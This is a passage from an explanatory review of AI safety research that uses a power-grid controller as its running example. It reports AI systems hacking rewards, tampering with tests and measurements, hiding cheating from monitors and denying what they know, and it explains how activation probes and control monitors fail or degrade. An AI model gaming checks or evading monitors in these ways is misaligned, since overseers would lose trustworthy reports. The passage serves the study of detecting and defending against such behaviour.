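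The timing of the signal differed between models. In Llama, the signal was high early in the written reasoning and then faded. In Qwen it rose towards the end, and in Falcon the pattern depended on how much hacking data the model was trained on. An operator who tuned an early alarm on one model would therefore have to recheck it on any other model.

Labelling each answer by the model variant that produced it takes little work, but the label can be wrong. A model trained to hack still answers some questions honestly, and those answers are labelled as hacks too. The classifier may also learn other differences between the two sets of training data, such as their style. Jiang and colleagues avoid this by labelling separate runs of the same model. Wilhelm and colleagues' approach seems better suited to checking whether training has given a generator a general habit of exploiting its grader. A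 developer could run that check after each round of training and then look more closely at individual outputs.

### Diagnosing hacking from likelihoods

The probabilities a language model assigns to each next token can also reveal an answer that satisfies a checker without answering the question. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) studies requests with a constraint that a program can check. In one example, DeepSeek V4 Pro had to include exactly five numbers in an explanation and returned only "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". The checker gave this full marks, but language-model judges rated it 2 out of 10 as an answer. The same model's answer had scored 9.33 without the constraint.

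Write *x* for the request, *c* for the constraint and *y* for the answer. By Bayes' rule, the best answer is the one that maximizes

log *p*(*c* | *y*, *x*) + log *p*(*y* | *x*)

The checker covers only the first term, which is about whether the answer meets the constraint. The second term is about whether the answer is a likely one for the request. To estimate it, Yoon and colleagues take a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, show it the request without the constraint, and average the log-probabilities it assigns to the answer's tokens. In three published pairs of models, the version trained further with automatic checkers met more constraints, but its answers were worse and less likely by this measure.

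This method uses the network's output probabilities, not its activations, so it isn't interpretability in the strict sense. But like a probe, it relies on a network's learned knowledge to judge an output that the verifier has passed.

Rewarding a higher likelihood directly can make answers worse. When Yoon and colleagues did this with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, likelihood rose but answer quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91 out of 10, because the model produced long, repetitive text. They therefore kept the likelihood within limits. The lower limit is the likelihood of the old model's answer to the request with its constraint, and the upper limit is the likelihood of its answer to the request without the constraint. An answer between the two limits earns a small bonus if it also meets a constraint, while an answer above the upper limit earns nothing.

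Across five model settings, ordinary training on the checker raised constraint satisfaction from 27% to 45% and lowered quality from 4.51 to 2.96. With the likelihood limits, satisfaction rose only to 35%, but quality was 4.59. The method assumes the old model already answers the plain request well. This assumption is often reasonable for a chatbot, but less so for a grid controller that nobody has written before.

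### Using the monitor in training

Jiang and colleagues also used their monitor to train the coding agent. In these runs the reward was

*R* − *λψ*

where *R* is 1 if the visible tests pass and 0 otherwise, *ψ* is the monitor's score between 0 and 1, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. The tests were read-only, and the researchers measured the results on 60 problems that the agent hadn't trained on.

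Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated fell from 82–91% without a penalty to 1–5% with *λ* at 2 or 10. Honest passes rose from 5–8% of attempts to 27–32%, so the agent did not just give up on problems it would have cheated on.

Weaker penalties were less effective. At *λ* = 1, 30% of passing solutions cheated, and at *λ* = 0.5, 81% did, about the same as with no penalty. The rewards largely explain this. At *λ* = 0.5, the monitor gave cheating solutions an average score of 0.88, so one that passed still earned 1 − 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.56, while a failed attempt earned about −0.08. Some of the training problems in these runs had a wrong answer in their visible tests, so no honest solution could pass and cheating earned the most reward. At *λ* = 10, the same cheating solution would earn −7.8.

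Under strong penalties, more than a third of the solutions that passed the visible tests and that the judge labeled honest still failed hidden tests. A monitor for shortcuts won't detect a solution that takes no shortcut but is wrong in a way the visible tests don't catch.

Strong penalties also make false alarms more harmful. Jiang and colleagues tried another probe, which reads the model's activations after the model is asked whether it responded truthfully. They fitted it before they had finished labelling the data. At *λ* = 10, the penalty on honest passing solutions averaged 1.99 late in the initial training, about twice the reward for passing. When training continued, the agent submitted empty solutions more and more often, reaching 90% of attempts by step 360. A version fitted to the completed labels avoided most of this decline.

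The main concern about penalizing a model when a monitor flags it is that the model may learn to conceal its cheating instead of stopping. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) gives reasons to take this concern seriously. Wong and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on coding problems and penalized it using either a probe or a language-model judge. In most runs, the model still learned to cheat. Artificial monitors that were right 70 or 90% of the time did as well as or better than real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, because their errors were random and gave the model no pattern to exploit.

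The two studies' results may differ because their probes learned from different kinds of data. Jiang and colleagues had 26,329 labelled shortcuts from the same model on the same kind of task. The basic probe of Wong and colleagues learned from other datasets, and a probe they fitted to outputs from their own coding task suppressed cheating much better. But a grid operator is unlikely to have thousands of labelled examples of a fault that nobody has discovered yet.

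### Training on a monitor or holding it out

*When should we train against a scheming monitor*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, describes the dilemma facing a developer who finds a model cheating. Leaving the behaviour in place may be unsafe, but training against the monitor may leave the model's motives unchanged and select for versions that are harder to detect. The essay proposes weighing that risk against the chance that the model learns to behave well more generally. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* tentatively argues for being more open to training on imperfect measures of good behaviour, while accepting that this partly rewards hiding bad behaviour.

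If a generator is trained against a probe, the absence of a flag may stop being good evidence that a program doesn't exploit a fault. Suppose the probe flags 90% of the programs that exploit a fault and 1% of the others. When it doesn't flag a program, the odds that the program exploits a fault fall to about a tenth of what they were. If training has reduced the catch rate to 20%, those odds fall by only about a fifth. The operator would see fewer flags whether the generator was exploiting fewer faults or the probe was missing more of them, and couldn't tell which from the probe alone.

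A monitor can give low suspicion scores to a model that is cheating. In *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, Zhou and Tao (2026) trained a model on a coding task, with penalties from monitors that estimated how early in its reasoning it had settled on an answer. Six runs ended with a median suspicion score of zero, but the share of outputs that passed the visible test and failed a hidden one ranged from 9 to 94% across them. An activation probe in the same study gave scores near zero from the first recorded step, and all three of its runs ended with more than 95% of outputs failing only the hidden test. The probe had never worked during training, because the researchers had validated it at one position in the text and the training software read it at another. They could tell which models were cheating only by running the hidden tests.

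Keeping a monitor out of training avoids optimizing against it directly, but it may still become less accurate. When Wong and colleagues trained against one language-model judge, its accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges they hadn't used fell by 30 to 34%. *Held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* concludes that there is no science of held-out monitors yet, which weakens safety arguments that depend on them.

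A held-out monitor may be more robust if it uses different evidence from the monitor used in training. In one of Jiang and colleagues' experiments, a penalty based on a text detector stopped working, and 46% of the passing solutions in later training were cheats. An activation monitor not used in that training still flagged 96% of the cheats. This is one experiment, but it suggests that the operator should hold out a different kind of monitor rather than a second copy of the one used in training.

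As a middle course, the developer could discard flagged outputs from training without penalizing them. Wong and colleagues recommend this for probes. It puts less pressure on the model to change its activations, though some runs still learned to cheat. The developer could also use some monitors to train against ordinary shortcuts and reserve others for detecting scheming. But the same activations may carry both signals, so training against shortcuts could also damage the signal of scheming.

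If the grid operator has only one good probe, it is probably best to keep it out of training. Training can rely on a better simulation and on audits of accepted programs, but the probe's evidence about an unknown fault is hard to replace. Training on a probe is easier to justify when, as in Jiang and colleagues' work, the shortcuts are familiar, labels are plentiful and hidden tests can show whether the cheating has stopped.

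### What an alarm means

An alarm from the HackTrace monitor isn't good evidence of intent to deceive. The monitor learned to flag agents that printed the expected outputs, but the prompts had permitted shortcuts, so those agents were arguably following their instructions.

The AUCs compare runs on the same problem, so the alarm doesn't merely reflect the task. MultiMax still reached 0.984 when the researchers compared only runs that had also ended on the same turn. But before the labels were complete, some of their other activation monitors had partly learned whether the code would pass the visible tests, which isn't the same as whether it cheated. Activations carry a lot of information about passing. With editable tests, a probe trained to predict passing had an AUC of 0.98.

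The monitor most likely responds to one or more correlates of shortcuts. Comments that name the shortcut are an obvious one, but they can't be the only one. Jiang and colleagues took 2,132 passing solutions from later training runs that contained none of a list of giveaway words, such as "hardcode" and "expected". An earlier version of the monitor still separated the cheating solutions from the rest with an AUC of 0.98. It might have been responding to the structure of the code, such as a program that prints a fixed answer. But a program can do that without cheating. In two of the cases where the human annotator disagreed with the labels, the program printed a constant because it was the right answer for every input.

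A correlate can be enough to decide which programs engineers should inspect, but it may not hold for a new kind of fault. When Jiang and colleagues trained monitors only on the version with editable tests, where most cheating is tampering, one activation monitor had an AUC of 0.99 on problems with editable tests and 0.67 on problems with read-only tests. MultiMax scored 0.98 and 0.96. The two performed about equally well on familiar shortcuts but had evidently learned different things, and the operator would discover this only by testing them on faults left out of training.

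Evidence of intent would have to be more specific. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes separate activation measures for whether a model represents a solution as correct, whether it expects the grader to accept it, and whether it is reasoning about an exploit. The researchers apply them to a fixed set of solutions that includes hacks, ordinary failures, robust honest solutions, and honest solutions that pass the grader but only partly do the job. The last group is a useful control because the grader wrongly accepts these solutions even though they involve no cheating.

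For the grid, engineers would learn much more from a high reading for "the verifier will accept this" together with a low one for "this is a good program" than from a general alarm for shortcuts. The two readings would suggest that the generator represents a gap between the simulation and the task, and would give engineers a reason to look for that gap. Researchers would also have to show that the generator uses this representation when it writes the program before they could call it intent.

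## Eliciting what the generator expects to happen

If a generator represents that its program will cause trouble on the real grid, engineers want it to report this when asked. Developers can train a network to answer such questions, but they can't check its answers to the questions that matter most. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK) is the problem of training a network to report what it represents even when nobody can check its answers.

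### The diamond and the camera

The standard example is the SmartVault, an imaginary security system described in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which was written for the Alignment Research Center. It is a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. The system is too complicated for people to operate, so an AI operates it while people watch the diamond through a camera.

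The core of the AI is a *predictor*, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions and predicts the footage that would follow. A second model, trained on human ratings, scores the predicted footage. The AI searches many action sequences and carries out the one with the best score. This design resembles a gatekeeper whose world model predicts only camera footage and whose specification is that the footage looks good to people.

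Some plans are too complicated for people to understand. One might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake, or make the camera show an old picture of the room. The predicted video would look perfect, so the AI could choose this plan over one that stops the thief.

Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor contains information about the theft that is missing from the video. It correctly predicted that the camera would go on showing a diamond after the theft, and it could hardly have done so without representing the tampering. To extract this information, developers could attach a *reporter*, an extra part that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in ordinary language. If the reporter answers "no" when asked whether the diamond is still on its pedestal, people can reject the plan without understanding how the theft worked.

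### Two reporters with the same training score

The obvious way to train a reporter, asking it questions that people can already answer, may not lead it to answer harder ones honestly, because at least two very different reporters would do well in this training.

The *direct translator* converts the predictor's internal state into human terms. For example, if the predictor stored what is at each point in space, the direct translator would find the point that contains the diamond and report whether that point is inside the vault. The *human simulator* takes only the actions and the video from the predictor, predicts what a person who saw them would conclude, and gives that as its answer.

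Ordinary training can't tell the two apart, for the following reasons:

1. People label the training cases, and they use only cases they are sure about. These might be plans from a weak AI that tampers with the camera only in obvious ways.
2. In such cases, what people conclude is also what happened. The direct translator gives the right answer because the predictor represents it, and the human simulator gives the same answer because people believe it.
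3. Training measures a reporter's error by comparing its answers with the labels. Both reporters match every label, so both have the same error.
4. Collecting more cases of the same kind doesn't help, and neither does testing on cases held out from training, because the two reporters agree on those as well.
5. Later, a stronger AI finds a plan that fools the camera. The direct translator reports that the diamond has gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

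Mistakes in the labels further favor the human simulator over the direct translator. Suppose people label 10,000 cases and an unusual reflection fools them in 50. Training counts the direct translator's correct answers in those 50 cases as errors, while the human simulator predicts the mistakes and gets a perfect score.

It is unclear whether training would produce the direct translator or the human simulator. The direct translator can reuse the predictor's work, which might make it the more likely result. The human simulator needs a model of how people reason, but that model might be simpler than a translation between two very different ways of describing the world.

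Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned this argument into theorems. They call the bad outcome an *evaluation simulator*, since the evaluator may not be a person. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the AI can learn to predict, then under their assumptions every AI that earns the most reward in all circumstances is an evaluation simulator. Even if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, training may still produce an evaluation simulator if the evaluator would be wrong elsewhere and training does not favor any of the equally capable AIs over the others.

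The second theorem shows that the bad outcome is possible, not that it is likely. Developers could also avoid it by using a method that does have a preference, such as one that examines the network's internals as well as its answers. Friedl and colleagues suggest interpretability as a source of such feedback, but they don't offer a solution.

A human simulator would be worse for the grid operator than no reporter at all, because engineers might mistake its answers for independent confirmation of their own conclusions. The engineers would train the reporter on simple programs whose effects they understand, then ask whether a complicated new program will cut anyone off. A human simulator would give the answer they would reach from their own simulation, even where it depends on their false belief that rooftop solar panels stay connected when the frequency dips.

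### Rewarding answers that depend on the world

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for training methods that might produce a direct translator. It received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, according to its *ELK prize results*, which also gives counterexamples to the main families of proposals.

One proposal starts from two situations in which the camera shows the same picture. In one, the diamond is safe, and in the other, a thief has taken it and hacked the camera. The human simulator gives the same answer in both because a person would see no difference, while the direct translator gives different answers. So developers could reward reporters whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes but the video stays the same.

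The counterexample is a reporter that uses the internal state as a source of random numbers. Suppose a person watching the video would put the chance of tampering at 1%. The reporter takes arbitrary digits from the predictor's activations and, for one combination in 100, answers that someone has tampered with the camera. Its answers depend on the internal state and earn the reward, but they are unrelated to whether the diamond is there. If simulating a person is much easier than translating, this reporter is also easier to learn than the honest one.

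Hidden cameras seem a more practical remedy, but they could fail. People would label the cases using footage that the predictor never had to predict. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* points out that the reporter could learn to predict the hidden footage too, and then give the answers that a person who had seen all the footage would give. The AI might find the cameras, or infer where people had probably put them.

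The researchers wanted a method that would work in the worst case, so they counted any counterexample against a proposal, however unlikely. A grid operator who only wants to install fewer bad programs can use a method that fails in strange cases, as long as it works often enough in ordinary ones.

Newer proposals still depend on how training generalizes. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a language model with evaluators of varying quality, telling it how good each one is, and then telling it in use that its evaluator is ideal. This is meant to make the model answer with everything it knows instead of what a limited evaluator would accept. But nobody can supply an ideal evaluator's labels during training, so the method relies on the model generalizing correctly from weaker evaluators.

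### Specifications that refer to beliefs

A gatekeeper could use a reporter directly. Engineers could write a specification such as "never do what you believe to be harmful" instead of listing every harm a program might do, because the list will always be incomplete. This specification would protect the engineers who forgot to mention service to customers if the generator understood that cutting off a small town is harmful.

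Dalrymple and colleagues point out that such a specification needs a reliable way to extract the system's beliefs, which is hard for a black-box model, and that "harm" is vague. If the extraction method were a human simulator, the rule would in effect become "never do what the engineers would recognize as harmful", and the engineers' own review of the simulation already covers much of that.

The rule would also remove one of the main strengths of their framework, that the verdict doesn't depend on who wrote the program. It would reject code from a better-informed generator that foresees harm but pass the same code from a careless one that doesn't.

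*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) proposes a gatekeeper that estimates the risk of harm without asking the generator. It weights many theories of the world by how well they fit the data, and calculates a cautious upper bound on the probability of harm under them. This is close to davidad's preference for building a world model over eliciting knowledge from a policy. But if all the theories leave out the solar panels, the bound won't account for the panels either.

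### What counts as a model's belief

To judge whether a reporter is honest, researchers need some idea of what the network believes. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) uses a behavioural definition, under which a model believes something if it consistently says so when asked directly. This is easy to test, but it can't be used for ELK, because a human simulator that always says the diamond is safe would count as believing it and so could never be dishonest.

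Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look inside the network instead. They propose four criteria for treating an internal representation as a belief, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- *Accuracy*: it is mostly right on subjects where the model should know the answer.
- *Coherence*: it gives consistent results for a sentence, its negation and its paraphrases.
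- *Uniformity*: researchers can read it in the same way across different subjects.
- *Use*: the model relies on it when it decides what to output.

Accuracy alone is not enough. In one case, researchers had fitted probes that distinguished true statements from false ones with over 80% accuracy, on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France" but none containing "not". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated statements, accuracy fell to between 40 and 60%, even after some further training on negations.

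A deeper problem may remain even with better test sentences. Researchers can label only statements whose truth is well established, and on those statements "true" coincides with "what most people accept". A probe could learn either one, and if it learned the second it would be another human simulator. *Safety Cases* (2024) noted that no study had yet definitively located a model's beliefs, or shown that language models represent beliefs at all beyond modelling what internet users believe.

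Three cases from the power grid show where the idea of belief becomes difficult.

**The generator is mistaken.** Suppose again that the generator learned about the grid only from the engineers' simulation. It honestly reports that nobody will lose power, but it is wrong. Even a perfect reporter can't reveal a harm that the generator doesn't foresee. Friedl and colleagues compare this to a football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. A referee who repeats one of their wrong offside calls is honest but not truthful. They prove that honest answers are also true if the AI is capable enough and has enough information, but an operator can't assume that either condition holds for a grid the generator has never observed.

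Their definition of honesty can also mislead a gatekeeper, because it counts an answer as honest if the AI considers it the most likely one. A generator that puts the chance of a blackout at 40% would be honest if it answered that there will be no blackout. Engineers should ask for the probability instead.

**The generator hasn't computed the consequence.** It may never have worked out what its program would do to a particular clinic, in which case it has nothing to report until somebody asks. The question may then prompt the network to work out an answer, which could be useful but isn't evidence about what the generator took into account when it wrote the program. Engineers also won't ask about a clinic they haven't thought of. Friedl and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same list of variables.

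**The generator represents the consequence without using it.** While writing the program, a language model that has read reports about solar panels might represent that the panels disconnect in a dip. A probe might detect this representation even though it has no effect on the code. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that carrying information isn't enough for belief, and under Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion of use, this representation wouldn't count as a belief either.

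The distinction matters if the engineers' specification forbids the generator from doing what it believes to be harmful, because they then need to know whether the representation is a belief. It doesn't matter for finding errors in the simulation, where a fact that the generator ignored is as useful as one it exploited.

### Redwood Research's measurement-tampering benchmark

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, ran the first systematic experiments on a problem like the SmartVault's. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduced four sets of text examples, each with several measurements of whether some desired outcome occurred. In *measurement tampering*, an AI makes the measurements look good without achieving the outcome.

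Each dataset has two parts. In the *trusted set*, which represents cases simple enough for people to understand, the measurements always match what happened. The *untrusted set* is larger and harder, and its measurements are sometimes wrong. An example whose measurements are all positive is a *real positive* if the outcome occurred and a *fake positive* if it didn't. The task is to tell real from fake positives in the untrusted set without any labels that distinguish them.

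One dataset turns the SmartVault into short Python programs. Each program starts with a diamond in a list called the vault. A "protector" and a "robber" then run code that may change the vault. Three measurements record how shiny the shiniest object is, how hard the hardest object is, and whether the word "Diamond" appears when the program prints the vault.

In one fake positive, the protector puts a rock as hard as a diamond at the front of the list. It also rewrites the shine measurement to always return the diamond's value, and rewrites the text that the vault prints. The robber then removes the diamond, which is the last object in the list. All three measurements are positive, but the vault contains only a rock.

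Roger and colleagues trained a language model to predict the measurements from the code. This model corresponds to the SmartVault's predictor. They then tried several ways of turning it into a detector of fake positives.

The two simplest methods served as baselines. One trains the model on the trusted set alone, and the other uses its confidence in its predictions of the measurements. The more elaborate methods were as follows:

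- *Probing for evidence of tampering* trains a probe to distinguish trusted examples from untrusted ones whose measurements disagree. If the vault prints "Diamond" but nothing in it is hard enough, something has interfered. The hope is that a probe trained on such botched tampering will also recognize tampering that succeeded.
- *Dirtiness probing* trains a probe to distinguish trusted positives from all untrusted positives, in the hope that the fake ones will look less like the trusted ones.
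- *Probing after concept erasure* removes the information about whether all the measurements are positive, then trains a probe on the trusted set. Let *n* be the direction, scaled to length 1, from the average activations of untrusted examples with a negative measurement to those of untrusted examples with none. The method replaces each set of activations *h* with *h* − (*h*·*n*)*n*. Real and fake positives have the same measurements, so a probe that can no longer rely on the measurements may rely on the diamond.
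- *Exclusion fine-tuning* retrains the model to predict whether all the measurements are positive, but leaves out untrusted examples where one is negative. The model then has less reason to connect signs of tampering with its prediction, and may base it on whether the diamond is there.

The score was the AUC for ranking real positives above fake ones. The researchers set a ceiling by training a probe on the true labels, which a real operator wouldn't have. The table's second column gives the AUC for predicting whether all the measurements would be positive. This matters because a model that can't predict the measurements may have no latent knowledge to elicit.

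| Dataset | AUC for predicting the measurements | Detection of fake positives |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a Python vault | 0.93 | Four methods clearly beat the baselines |
| Stories about an AI with a profit target, which may deceive its auditors | 0.91 | The tampering probe did best, and the ceiling was nearly perfect |
| Edited texts, where the model must work out whether one condition held | 0.75 | The tampering probe beat the baselines but fell well short of the ceiling |
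| Short functions that pass their tests but may be wrong | 0.80 | No method did better than the baselines, which were far below the ceiling |

Roger and colleagues report in their detailed results that no method came close to the ceiling on the first two datasets, but in their discussion they describe the best methods as almost matching it. Either way, their experiments show that a detector can sometimes find successful tampering without having seen a labelled example of it.

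The failure on the function dataset is a bad sign for grid programs, because that dataset is the most realistic of the four. But the model predicted the test results poorly on this dataset, which also had no botched tampering to learn from. The tampering in all four datasets was fixed in advance, so nothing in the experiments was optimized to avoid detection.

The best method, probing for evidence of tampering, has a further problem when applied to the power grid, because it needs measurements that can disagree when something goes wrong. If the simulation doesn't model solar panels disconnecting, none of its measurements will reflect it, so they will all agree. The method would work better with a separate source of measurements, such as sensors on an isolated part of the real network.

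### Flagging unusual activations

*Mechanistic anomaly detection* checks only whether the network is working in an unusual way, without trying to find out what it believes. Engineers would record the generator's activations on programs they trust, then flag any new program for which the activations are very different. They wouldn't need an example or even a description of the fault.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested this for EleutherAI, an AI research group, in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They used models trained to answer correctly when the prompt contains a name such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contains a name such as Bob. Mallen and colleagues had introduced such models and, according to *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026), found that probes in the middle layers could often recover the right answer whatever the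 model answered.

Johnston and colleagues trained their detectors only on easy questions with Alice-like names. They then tested them on hard questions with new names of both kinds. One of the simpler detectors gives each set of activations *h* the score

√((*h* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*h* − *μ*))

where *μ* is the average of the trusted activations and *Σ* describes how they vary. This is the *Mahalanobis distance*. It counts a change as large if it is large compared with the usual variation in that direction. The researchers also tried sparse autoencoders, estimates of how much each part of the network affected the answer, and several other methods.

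No detector worked for every model and subject. The table gives the average AUC across detectors, with the best result in brackets.

| Subject of the questions | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 (1.00) | 0.93 (1.00) |
| Multiplication | 0.89 (1.00) | 0.92 (1.00) |
| City populations | 0.91 (0.99) | 0.49 (0.58) |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.80 (0.95) | 0.52 (0.58) |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 (0.76) | 0.53 (0.74) |

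The test conditions can explain some of the detectors' failures. Llama hadn't properly learned to behave differently for Bob on the hemisphere questions, so there was little to detect, and the population questions had a badly unbalanced mix of answers. But both models had clearly learned the faulty behaviour for sentiment, and the average detector did no better than chance there.

Some of the successes are also less impressive than they look, because in the original version of the task every normal question named Alice and every faulty one named Bob, so a detector could do well by recognizing the name. Adding more names made detection harder on nearly every subject. The detectors also flagged Bob about as well when the faulty rule happened to give the right answer as when it gave a wrong one. They may have detected the different way of working out the answer, or they may still have been responding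 to something about the names.

An operator would also have to deal with new programs being unusual by design. A generator that finds a better way to balance the grid may have activations unlike any in the trusted set, and the detector can't distinguish a clever idea from an exploited fault. Johnston and colleagues think the method may suit low-stakes uses, but that high-stakes ones probably need better detectors and tests.

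### Reading out more than a model reports

More recent work often starts with knowledge that researchers have trained into a model, so that they can check whether a technique recovers it. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), researchers trained models to use a fact, such as the user's gender, but to deny knowing it. Another language model then tried to discover the secret. Access to tools that read the activations consistently helped, but the most effective technique used only text. The researchers wrote the beginning of the trained model's answer and let it complete the rest, which often revealed the secret. An engineer should probably try text-only techniques on a generator before building a probe, although a fact that a model was trained to deny may be easier to elicit than one it has never stated.

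Models also leave out information that nobody has trained them to hide. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers changed a model's answer while it was writing. All 19 models registered the change, in that they assigned lower probabilities to the text that followed. Almost none could describe what had happened, and those that mentioned something odd attributed it to a typo or a joke. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) found that even models that can recognize a tampered conversation when asked about it mention the tampering unprompted less than 1% of the time. So when a generator's report contains no warning, engineers shouldn't conclude that the generator has no relevant information, and they should at least ask it.

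Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied which internal representations a model can report. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words a set of activations makes the model more likely to say, now or later. For each layer, they measured how a small change in the activations affects the final layer, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts to get a matrix *J*. To get a ranked list of words, they multiply the activations *h* by *J* and apply the model's usual last step for choosing words.

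The lens can reveal things the output doesn't. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read code with a bug in it, the lens showed that the model had detected it. In a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code, the lens showed words such as "secretly" and "trick". If a word like "unrealistic" appeared while the generator was writing its program, a grid operator would have good reason to look more closely at the simulation.

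But the same study suggests that a model can report only a small part of what it represents. Gurnee and colleagues split the activations for a concept, such as a particular sport, into a part that the lens can express in a few words and a remainder. The first part accounted for 6 to 7% of the variation. They then asked the model to think of an item and name it, and swapped in a different item using one part or the other. The new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials when they used the small part, but in only 5% when they used the much larger remainder.

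A model can also use information that the lens doesn't show. When Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a passage in the past tense, it chose a suitable word, but "past" appeared in the lens only when the researchers asked when the events took place. Similarly, a generator might write a program that depends on solar panels never disconnecting, without being able to report that the program does.

This matters for proposals that rely on a model putting its knowledge into words. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a predictor that must state the hidden facts behind its predictions in ordinary language and is penalized when it gives them inconsistent probabilities. This should make it harder for the predictor to give a plausible explanation that doesn't support its conclusion. But the design covers only knowledge that the predictor can put into words, and the paper acknowledges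 that ELK isn't fully resolved.

A word that appears in the lens doesn't necessarily reflect a belief either. When the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied out a sentence about a painting, "orange" came to the top of the list. Telling a model to ignore a topic also made that topic more likely to appear than not mentioning it. If "blackout" appears while the generator is writing a grid program, the generator may expect a blackout or may be working out how to prevent one.

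## Auditing the world model behind the verifier

If the gatekeeper's world model is a trained neural network, engineers can use interpretability tools on it as well as on the generator. This is worth doing because the verifier treats all of the network's predictions as correct. Developers usually report a simulator's average error on records they kept out of its training, but that average is a poor guide to its accuracy in the unusual states a generator may steer towards. For instance, the grid program that let the frequency run low ran into the simulation's errors a hundred times as often as the old controllers had.

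*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen et al., 2024) gives the extreme example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until all are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a model that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, chooses a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

Engineers can audit a learned simulator by comparing its predictions with what happens, testing whether its predictions describe one coherent world, finding its state variables in the activations and changing them, or replacing the network with a program that people can read.

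### Comparing predictions with outcomes

Comparing predictions with real outcomes can reveal any kind of error, but only in the states that engineers test. Learned simulators tend to go wrong in states that are rare in their training data. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) trained a 350-million-parameter simulator on video from 200 control tasks, such as walking robots and arcade games, and found that its errors clustered in states with little training data. Given an unfamiliar maze, such a simulator might put the player and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze it was trained on. It could also produce a plausible video that hardly depended on the player's actions.

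Hansen and Wang found three warning signals that require no labels. One is how much a prediction varies when the simulator repeats it with different random noise. Each signal's correlation with the real error was about 0.8 in absolute value. Engineers could use signals like these to choose which states to test.

A gatekeeper also has to predict what a new program would change, and a simulator that forecasts well can still fail at this. In *CivWorldBench* (2026), a test of language models as simulators of small artificial societies, GLM-5.3 was the best at forecasting quantities, but another model was better at predicting whether an intervention would raise or lower them. Nearly all the models' estimates of the size of these effects were less accurate than assuming no effect.

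Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, compared five sizes of a published planning model on a simulated running robot. All five predicted rewards with little error. Their errors in predicting how actions would move the robot varied much more, and the models with larger movement errors performed worse (a rank correlation of −0.90). The largest model had one of the best reward predictions but the worst movement predictions, and its performance collapsed. Five related models on one task are weak evidence, but an operator who checked only predicted operating costs could likewise trust a model that predicts the effects of actions badly.

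Engineers should test long simulated runs as well as single steps. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) derives a bound on planning error that can grow with the square of the number of steps, even when each prediction is nearly right.

### Testing whether the predictions describe one world

Vafa and colleagues trained language-model-style networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi trips in Manhattan, built from real pickup and drop-off points. The true map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each network had to produce the turns from a given starting point to a given destination. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips.

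Two trips that reach the same intersection with the same destination leave a driver with the same legal options. The researchers therefore gave each network two different routes to the same point and checked whether it allowed the same continuations after both. The result appears in the table as the coherence score, and a correct map would score 1. For the last column, they replaced one turn in ten with the legal turn that the network ranked lowest, and counted how often it still completed a valid route.

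| Routes used in training | Next turn is legal | Probe finds current location | Coherence score | Valid routes with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 6% |
| Shortest routes with simulated traffic | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 4% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 100% |

The researchers also drew the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. It contained streets with impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. To test whether occasional errors could explain this, they added errors at the same rate to routes from the true map, and the map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real Manhattan. A probe could read the current location from all of these networks, so finding a readable location inside a network doesn't show that the network has a coherent map.

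In a later study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network had learned the laws behind its predictions. They trained a 109-million-parameter network on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then trained it a little further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force depends on both masses and the distance between them. The search returned a different, incorrect formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and three of the formulas left out distance. When the search was run on a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, it found the correct law every time.

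*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) replies that the fault lies in how the network learns. The same kind of network can learn the Newtonian model if it has a few simple assumptions built in, such as that space is smooth and that recent positions matter most. This is encouraging for simulator builders, but they would still have to test which model a particular network had learned.

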